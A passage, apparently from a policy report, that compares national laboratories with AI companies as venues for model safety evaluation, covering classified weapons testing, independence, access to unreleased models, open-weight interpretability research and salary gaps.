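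Some tests belong at a weapons laboratory because it has cleared staff and secure computers. For example, to judge whether a model gives useful help with designing a nuclear weapon, evaluators need to know which answers are correct, and much of that information is classified. A company could not start the same test right away, even with an unlimited budget.

Independence is another reason to use a sponsor. A publicly funded laboratory has less to gain from a good result than a developer testing its own model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory took part in TrustLLM, a shared set of tests for language models from several developers. None of the models was truly trustworthy by its standards, and the best one at recognising stereotypes was right only 65 per cent of the time. This kind of work suits a laboratory, but Livermore does not name the sponsor of its part, so it is unclear which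 funding system supported it.

Access to the most advanced models may limit research on them more than funding rules do. Chen's team also had an agent improve an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and reached a safety score of 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the version Anthropic released. A scientist outside Anthropic would have needed the company's permission to do this experiment, even with a flexible project code.

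Publicly funded researchers mostly work with models they can download. George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026) describes a federally funded project that aims to automate much of interpretability research. Its leader mainly studies open-weight models because commercial ones are proprietary. Open-weight models are becoming more competitive, so lack of access to commercial models may matter less for general questions about how language models work. It still prevents outsiders from finding a fault that exists only in a company's newest model.

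Laboratories may also struggle to hire the people they need. At the salary assumed in the example, a laboratory spends $195,000 a year on a scientist's pay and benefits, less than a sixth of what Anthropic spends on its average employee. Even if a laboratory gave an interpretability researcher a broad project code and all the processors she asked for, it could still lose her to a company that pays several times as much and lets her study its unreleased models.
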